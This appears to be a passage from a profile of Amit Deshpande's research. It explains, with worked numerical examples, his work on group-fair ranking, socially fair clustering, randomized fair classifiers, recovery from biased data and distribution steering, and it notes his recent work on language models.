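Drawing a split uniformly takes some care when there are more than two groups. Suppose three groups share four places and each must get one or two. The possible splits are 2-1-1, 1-2-1 and 1-1-2. Tossing a coin to decide whether the third group gets one place or two would produce 1-1-2 half the time instead of a third. To avoid this, the algorithm builds a table of how many ways the first few groups can share any number of places. Here, the first two groups can share three places in two ways but two places in only one, so the third group should get one place with probability 2/3. For k places and ℓ groups this takes time of order k²ℓ, or roughly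 50,000 steps for 100 places and five groups.

Vempala suggested the proof that this works. The probability of any split is a product of ratios of table entries, and everything cancels except 1 divided by the total number of fair splits. The table resembles one that Vempala, Daniel Štefankovič and Eric Vigoda had used to count solutions to the knapsack problem.

The paper's second algorithm has even closer links to Deshpande's earlier circle. It is based on a method that Kannan and Vempala published in 1997, and it uses a random walk by Ben Cousins and Vempala. The algorithm treats each split as a point with whole-number coordinates inside a many-sided solid. It uses the walk to draw a random point from a slightly enlarged copy of the solid, rounds it to whole numbers, and tries again if the result breaks the limits. The output is only approximately uniform, and the bound on the running time,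 of order k²ℓ² apart from logarithmic and error terms, requires a wide enough gap between the minimums and maximums. In the team's tests, the algorithm was still much faster than the table for long lists.

They ran both algorithms on the German credit data and on the 2009 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology, where women were a quarter of the candidates but very rare among the top scorers. Across 1,000 sampled rankings, the protected group's share of each rank stayed almost constant down the list. The 2021 underranking algorithm, run with similar limits, kept much closer to the scores but put most of the protected candidates towards the bottom of the top 100. The new paper thus exposed a weakness in the old one, because a limit on a block of 100 places does not control the order within it.

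Gorantla and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a reliable order within each group, and leave noisy orders as an open problem. They also warn that random rankings can be "risky and opaque" in one-time, high-risk decisions. A candidate who applies for one job gains little if a different draw would have ranked them first.

### Individual candidates and trained rankers

The first axiom can be unfair to individuals. If two members of a group have almost the same estimated merit, the one with the lower estimate always ranks below the other, even if the difference is just measurement error. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding limits on each individual's chances. For example, a candidate might have to appear on the first page at least 40% of the time. Anay Mehrotra was at Yale, and the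 paper appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Earlier methods calculated each candidate's probability of appearing in each position, then broke these probabilities down into a mixture of rankings. Those rankings could violate the group limits, typically by about √k places on a page of k, or three on a page of ten. The new algorithm breaks down only the probabilities of being on each page, then orders each page by merit. It can always find a mixture in which every assignment of candidates to pages respects the group limits. The team connects this step to a result on matching problems by Atasi Panda, another of Louis's students, with Louis and Prajakta Nimbhorkar.

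The main theorem guarantees both kinds of fairness and puts a floor under the loss of utility, which here means the candidates' merit weighted by how much attention each position gets. The expected utility is at least

(average attention on a page) / (attention to its first position)

times the best possible under the same constraints. With a standard formula for attention, this is 0.81 for pages of two and 0.64 for pages of four. For pages of ten it is only 0.45, so the guarantee is weak for realistic pages. The experiments are more encouraging, since the algorithm lost at most 6% of utility compared with existing methods.

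All these algorithms adjust existing scores. Gorantla and colleagues instead build ex-post fairness into the training of the system that produces the scores. They describe the method in the paper with the coin-toss example, *Optimizing Learning-to-Rank Models for Ex-Post Fair Relevance*, which appeared in 2024 at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval. Their coauthor Eshaan Bhansali, of the University of California, Berkeley, did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft Research in Bangalore.

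They start from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking from the top and picks each remaining item with probability proportional to e raised to its score. Correcting the model's rankings for fairness only after training means optimising it for rankings that users will never see. Discarding unfair rankings until a fair one appears can take far too long. The team instead draws the group for each place from the IJCAI distribution, then uses Plackett–Luce to choose items within each group. Because the scores do not affect which groups are drawn, the training calculation separates into one part per group.

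In tests on film ratings, German credit records and American mortgage data, every ranking met the limits. Relevance was usually higher than with the standard training method, and higher than when the team corrected that method's rankings afterwards, but training took about 12 to 51 times as long as the standard method.

Like the earlier algorithms, these two need to know which group each item belongs to. The papers partly address more complicated groups. The 2021 paper treats each combination of age and gender as a separate group, and the AIES algorithm can impose limits for Black women within a wider group of all women. But neither approach helps if the labels are missing or wrong, and the 2021 paper notes that its data sets record only two genders.

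Gorantla spoke about the three later ranking papers at Georgia Tech in October 2023. Ken (2023) mentions Vempala's announcement of the talk in *Fairness and Sampling*, a post on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*. Ken adds that if the best restaurant in a city is in a district that critics seldom visit, its ratings will be less precise, and errors are more likely to push it below its rivals than to help it. Ken asks whether sampling methods like Gorantla's could compensate for this, but does not answer.

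### Fair clustering and the return to subspaces

The collaboration's other paper returns to the subject of Deshpande's thesis. In *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering*, Gorantla, Gowda and colleagues (2022) look for the clustering that minimises the highest average error of any protected group. Two teams had introduced this aim for k-means at about the same time, one of them consisting of Vempala, Mehrdad Ghadiri and Samira Samadi. Kishen Gowda, of the University of Maryland, shared first authorship with Gorantla.

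The new paper extends the aim from centres to subspaces. Suppose 90 members of group A are points at distance 1 from the origin along the horizontal axis, and 10 members of group B are at distance 1 along the vertical axis. The horizontal axis is the line that best fits the data as a whole, but it gives group A no error and group B an average squared error of 1. The socially fair choice is a diagonal line, which gives both groups an average squared error of 1/2. This halves the worse-off group's error but raises the total squared error over all 100 points from 10 to 50.

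The algorithm first replaces each group with a coreset, a small weighted sample on which any clustering costs nearly the same as on the full data. The combined coresets also work for the socially fair cost, because if every group's cost is nearly right, so is the largest. The algorithm then tries every way of dividing the combined sample into clusters and finds good centres or subspaces for each.

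The result is within a factor 1 + ε of the best possible for centres, but the factor for subspaces is larger and grows with the number of groups. The subspace result relies on a rounding method for subspace approximation that Deshpande, Madhur Tulsiani and Vishnoi published in 2011. Trying every division takes time exponential in the size of the sample, so for the experiments Gorantla and colleagues used a faster heuristic that alternates between assigning points and moving centres. On income, credit and bank data, the heuristic did about as well as the k-means algorithm of Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala with two groups, and better with more than two.

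## Fair classification, biased data and the use of chance

A ranking puts candidates in order, while a classifier accepts or rejects each one. Since 2022 Deshpande has also studied how accurate a classifier can be under a fairness rule, and what happens when its data are biased. He did most of this work with Sushant Agarwal and Mohit Sharma. Agarwal was at the University of Waterloo when his first paper with Deshpande appeared, and later moved to Northeastern University. Sharma was a doctoral student at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi, where Deshpande and Rajiv Ratn Shah supervised him.

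Sharma describes how this came about in his thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (Sharma, 2026). He had started a doctorate on learning from web videos and wanted to move into theory. Madhavan Mukund of Chennai Mathematical Institute put him in touch with Deshpande, and their planned single meeting turned into six months of discussions. Microsoft Research India then supported him for four years with a fellowship and several internships.

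### Two definitions of a fair decision

These papers mostly use two versions of group fairness. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate only among the qualified people in each group, meaning those whose true outcome is positive, such as borrowers who would repay. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 30 of 100 in another. A lender who accepts exactly those 90 people satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

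Sharma points out that demographic parity ignores errors, which is a serious weakness. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the best 20% of one group and a random 20% of the other. Equal opportunity would normally rule this out, because random selection would accept only a fifth of the second group's qualified members.

Either requirement can reduce accuracy. Without either, the Bayes-optimal classifier accepts everyone whose probability of a positive outcome is at least 1/2, regardless of group.

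### What a coin toss adds

In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) showed that a randomized classifier can be more accurate than any deterministic one under the same fairness rule, although randomization never improves accuracy when there is no such rule.

Suppose two groups are the same size and the classifier sees only which score band a person is in. Group 1 has two equal bands, whose members are qualified with probability 0.8 and 0.2. Group 2 has three equal bands, with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. A deterministic rule makes the same decision for everyone in a band, so it can accept none, half or all of group 1, and none, a third, two thirds or all of group 2. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates, so the rule must accept everyone or no one. A randomized classifier can instead accept group 2's top band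 and toss a fair coin for each member of its middle band. This gives group 2 an expected acceptance rate of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, the same as accepting only the upper band of group 1.

| Rule | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, no fairness rule | 1/2 | 2/3 | 20% |
| Most accurate fair rule without chance | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| Most accurate fair rule with chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 22% |

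The paper's theorem for demographic parity is that the best fair rule always sorts each group by probability and accepts the top share r of each, using chance only if the cut-off falls inside a band. The proof is an exchange argument. For a fixed r, replacing an accepted person with a rejected one from a higher band in the same group can only reduce the expected error.

A second theorem makes the best r easy to find. Accepting one more person whose label is positive with probability s changes the expected number of errors by 1 − 2s, since it adds an error with probability 1 − s and removes one with probability s. As r grows, s falls, so the error rate first decreases and then increases. Its lowest point is at the edge of a band in one of the groups, so in the example we only need to check r = 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. Agarwal and Deshpande prove similar theorems for equal opportunity and for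 equal false positive rates, where the two groups may need different acceptance rates.

The theorems assume that the classifier has access to each person's group and that its designer knows the whole data distribution. The size of the advantage also depends on requiring the rates to be exactly equal. With 100 equal bands in one group and 101 in the other, a deterministic rule could still match the rates exactly only at 0 and 1. But it could always keep them within one percentage point, which many people would consider fair enough.

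The second half of the paper is about a regulator who releases data to a company it does not trust. The regulator wants to transform the data so that any classifier built from them is fair. In the example, it could use the randomized rule to replace each person's data with the label "upper" or "lower". Half of each group would be "upper", so any rule based on the labels would accept both groups at the same rate, and the best one would still have an error rate of 22%. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that there is always such a transformation that reduces accuracy no more than the fairness rule itself does.

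### Robustness, and an objection

Randomization also makes fair classifiers more robust to corrupted data, as Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*. A 1988 result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li implies that without a fairness rule, a small corruption of the data has a proportionally small effect on the accuracy of the best classifier. Agarwal and colleagues found that under a fairness rule, this remains true for randomized classifiers but not for deterministic ones.

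A small change to the example shows why. Suppose both groups have two equal bands, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Accepting both upper bands is fair and has an error rate of 20%. If a recording mistake then moves one person in a thousand in group 2 from the upper band to the lower, the upper bands contain 50% of group 1 and 49.9% of group 2. A deterministic rule can again match the acceptance rates only by accepting everyone or no one, so its error rate rises to about 50%. A randomized rule can match them by also accepting a few people at random from group 2's lower band, which barely changes its error rate.

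Deshpande himself set out the case against chance in an October 2025 talk, Ashoka University's *Randomization* (2025). People often toss coins to break ties fairly, but even a fair coin toss treats similar people differently for no valid reason. In the first example, two members of group 2's middle band have identical records, but one may get a loan while the other does not. This also conflicts with the principle behind his 2019 work on fair labels, that people with the same probability should get the same decision. Agarwal and Deshpande also mention the practical problem that someone who applies twice may get two different answers.

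Agarwal and colleagues partly answer the objection by proving that the best randomized classifier needs to use chance for at most one data point. But a data point in this theory is a combination of features that many people can share. In the 2022 paper's example, everyone in one group has the same recorded features, so half the population is classified by chance. The result is therefore much more reassuring when the data distinguish people finely.

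### Recovering from biased data

In August 2026 Deshpande gave a seminar at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bangalore. The abstract lists two questions: when the error rate of the best fair classifier stays stable as the data shift, and when one can recover a fair classifier from biased data (ICTS, 2026).

In *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl had answered the second question by showing that if the training data are biased, requiring equal opportunity can lead to the most accurate classifier for the true population. The result was surprising because researchers usually expect a fairness rule to reduce accuracy.

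Suppose an advantaged group has 1,500 applicants and a disadvantaged group has 500. In each group, half the applicants have strong records and half have weak ones. Of the applicants with strong records, 80% are qualified, compared with 20% of those with weak records. The best rule accepts the applicants with strong records from both groups. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because it accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group.

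Now suppose that half of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are missing from the training data, and that 40% of those who remain are wrongly labelled unqualified. Of the group's strong applicants, 60 now appear as qualified and 90 as unqualified, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will reject the whole group.

| Rule | Error on the biased data | Error on the true population |
|---|---|---|
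| Accept strong applicants from the advantaged group only | 20% | 27.5% |
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 21.6% | 20% |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, which accepts none of the disadvantaged group's qualified members. The test still works on the biased data because the omissions and wrong labels affect qualified people at random, whatever their records. Strong applicants make up 60 of the 75 people still listed as qualified, the same 80% as before.

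The theorem has two conditions. In the biased data for both groups together, accepting strong applicants must be right more often than wrong, and so must rejecting weak ones. In this example, accepting strong applicants is right 660 times and wrong 240 times, and rejecting weak ones is right 810 times and wrong 165 times. With these rates of bias, recovery fails only if the disadvantaged group makes up at least five sixths of the population.

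Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended this result with a different proof. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024. They start from a formula for how the bias changes the probability p that a person is qualified:

probability in the biased data = (1 − ν)p / (p + c(1 − p))

Here ν is the share of the remaining qualified people whom the data mislabel, and c is the rate at which unqualified people stay in the data divided by the rate for qualified people. In the example, ν is 0.4 and c is 2, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.2 becomes about 0.07. The formula never changes the order of people within a group, so the ranking from the biased data is still correct for each group and only the cut-off is wrong.

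Blum and Stangl had assumed that every label has the same chance of being noisy. Sharma and Deshpande proved that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this case. They also allowed the noise to vary from person to person, up to a limit below one half. For arbitrary data, they let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases, and the fairness rule then recovers the right decisions on the rest. Another version covers restricted families of classifiers, provided that the best classifier in the family stays the best when the data is slightly distorted.

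These results assume that the most accurate classifier for the true population is already fair. The versions without abstention also assume that both groups have the same share of qualified people. Nobody can check these assumptions from the biased data alone. The numbers in the example would be the same if only 40% of the disadvantaged group's strong applicants were really qualified, but the fairness rule would then reduce accuracy. Sharma and Deshpande call their models of bias simplistic and say the models can't faithfully represent historical and social biases.

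Repeated bias is harder to undo. Sharma and Deshpande give an upper limit on the number of rounds of bias that still allow recovery. With the noise and group sizes of the example, the limit is 13 rounds if each round can remove up to 10% of the disadvantaged group's unqualified members.

Practical algorithms do less well than the theory suggests. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah compared several in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), adding different amounts of under-representation and label bias to the training data. They used synthetic data and several standard data sets, including Adult, Bank Marketing and Credit. Logistic regression with no fairness rule stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than many of the methods designed to be fair.

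Some of those methods change the data before training, some change the training itself, and others adjust the decisions afterwards. In theory, all three approaches can produce the same best fair classifier. Sharma reports that the methods' results differed significantly in these simulations, and that some methods failed to reduce unfairness as the bias changed. The recovery theorems describe the best fair classifier for a known distribution, so they don't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find it from a limited sample.

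### Steering the data instead of the classifier

Another approach is to change the data so that the most accurate classifier is automatically fair. Sharma, Deshpande, Shah and Chiranjib Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IISc, do this in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

Sharma and colleagues call a distribution ideal if its Bayes-optimal classifier is exactly fair, whatever the relative costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting someone. This condition is weaker than the one in the 2022 paper, which required every classifier built on the transformed data to be fair. They now call such a requirement absurd, because it would make the groups' data nearly identical.

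For data that follow bell curves, they turn the definition into conditions that are easy to check. Suppose qualified people in group 1 score 70 on average and unqualified people score 50, while the averages in group 2 are 55 and 45. All the standard deviations are 10, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate cut-offs are halfway between the averages, at 60 and 50. In group 1, 84% of qualified people pass, but only 69% do in group 2, because the averages are two standard deviations apart in group 1 and only one in group 2. Ideal data must have the same separation, measured in standard deviations, in both groups. The ratio of qualified to unqualified people and the ratio of their standard deviations must also be the same in both groups.

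The method looks for the ideal distribution nearest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If it changes only group 2, the nearest one has averages of about 58.4 and 41.6 and a standard deviation of about 8.4. The best classifier on these data accepts 84% of qualified people in both groups. Finding the nearest distribution is a convex problem, and so fairly easy, when only one group changes. When both groups may change, the problem is not convex, and for a single feature the team searches over one scaling factor.

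Steering the data doesn't make the original scores more informative. In the example, group 2's best cut-off is 50 both before and after the change, so applying it to the original applicants still accepts only 69% of the qualified ones. The paper bounds the unfairness remaining on the original data by the square root of 8 times the divergence. With groups of equal size, this bound allows a gap of up to 58 percentage points, while the actual gap is 15.

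The team also applied the method to the internal representations of language models, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. In the first experiment, a classifier used representations from Llama 2 7B to predict people's professions from short online biographies. For each profession, the team measured the gap between men and women in how often the prediction was right. Steering reduced this gap for every profession and often matched or beat two existing methods, MiMiC and LEACE. All the methods had similar accuracy, between 0.77 and 0.79.

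The second experiment steered Llama 3 8B towards writing more joyful film reviews, with GPT-4 scoring the joy. Existing steering worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate adjustment from the new method improved the horror reviews, but too large an adjustment made the steering less effective. The experiment shows that the method can even out a model's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about discrimination because film genres are not protected groups.

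### Checking fairness with incomplete records

Deshpande, Mohit Sharma and Kirankumar Shiragur also worked with Das and others on the 2025 paper about cheaper fairness audits. It deals with partial feedback, where outcomes are unknown for some people, such as the refused loan applicants in Deshpande's earlier causal work with Amit Sharma.

An auditor can check demographic parity from the decisions alone, but equal opportunity depends on whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which is unknown. Suppose 90 borrowers from group A and 45 from group B repaid their loans. If 10 of the refused applicants in group A and 5 in group B would have repaid, the bank accepted 90% of the qualified people in each group. If 45 of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, the bank accepted only half of that group's qualified people. The bank's records are the same in both cases. Lending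 to some of the people it would otherwise refuse would help the auditor tell which case is true, but the audit would cost the bank money when those borrowers defaulted.

*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (November 2026) addresses a related problem. It estimates the best accuracy that any classifier could reach at each level of fairness, using only each person's probability of a positive outcome. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah worked on it with Masashi Sugiyama, who had hosted Sharma at the RIKEN research institute in Tokyo. The error rates in the first table of this section come from the same kind of calculation, since accepting someone whose probability of a positive outcome is 0.8 adds 0.2 to the expected number of errors. Sharma says the estimates can serve as a benchmark for existing methods. They can only be as good as the probabilities,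 and he names the effect of badly calibrated probabilities as a subject for future work.

### Language models

Deshpande's Microsoft profile now lists his interests as fairness and robustness, and the reasoning and fine-tuning of large language models. It mentions sampling only as past work. An earlier version listed sampling among his current subjects and did not mention language models.

His publications show the same change. In 2024 he published *NICE: To Optimize In-Context Examples or Not?* with Pragya Srivastava, Satvik Golechha and Amit Sharma. dblp lists it under ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In-context examples are worked examples put in a prompt to show a model what to do. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper listed by ML Anthology, is about fine-tuning models on judgements of which answers are better.

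*Characterizing Deep Research*, from August 2025, proposes a formal definition and a benchmark for deep research, in which an AI system searches many sources and combines what it finds. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Abhinav Java is the first of its nine authors. The others include Amit Sharma, Nagarajan Natarajan and Navin Goyal, who is Deshpande's colleague in the algorithms group.
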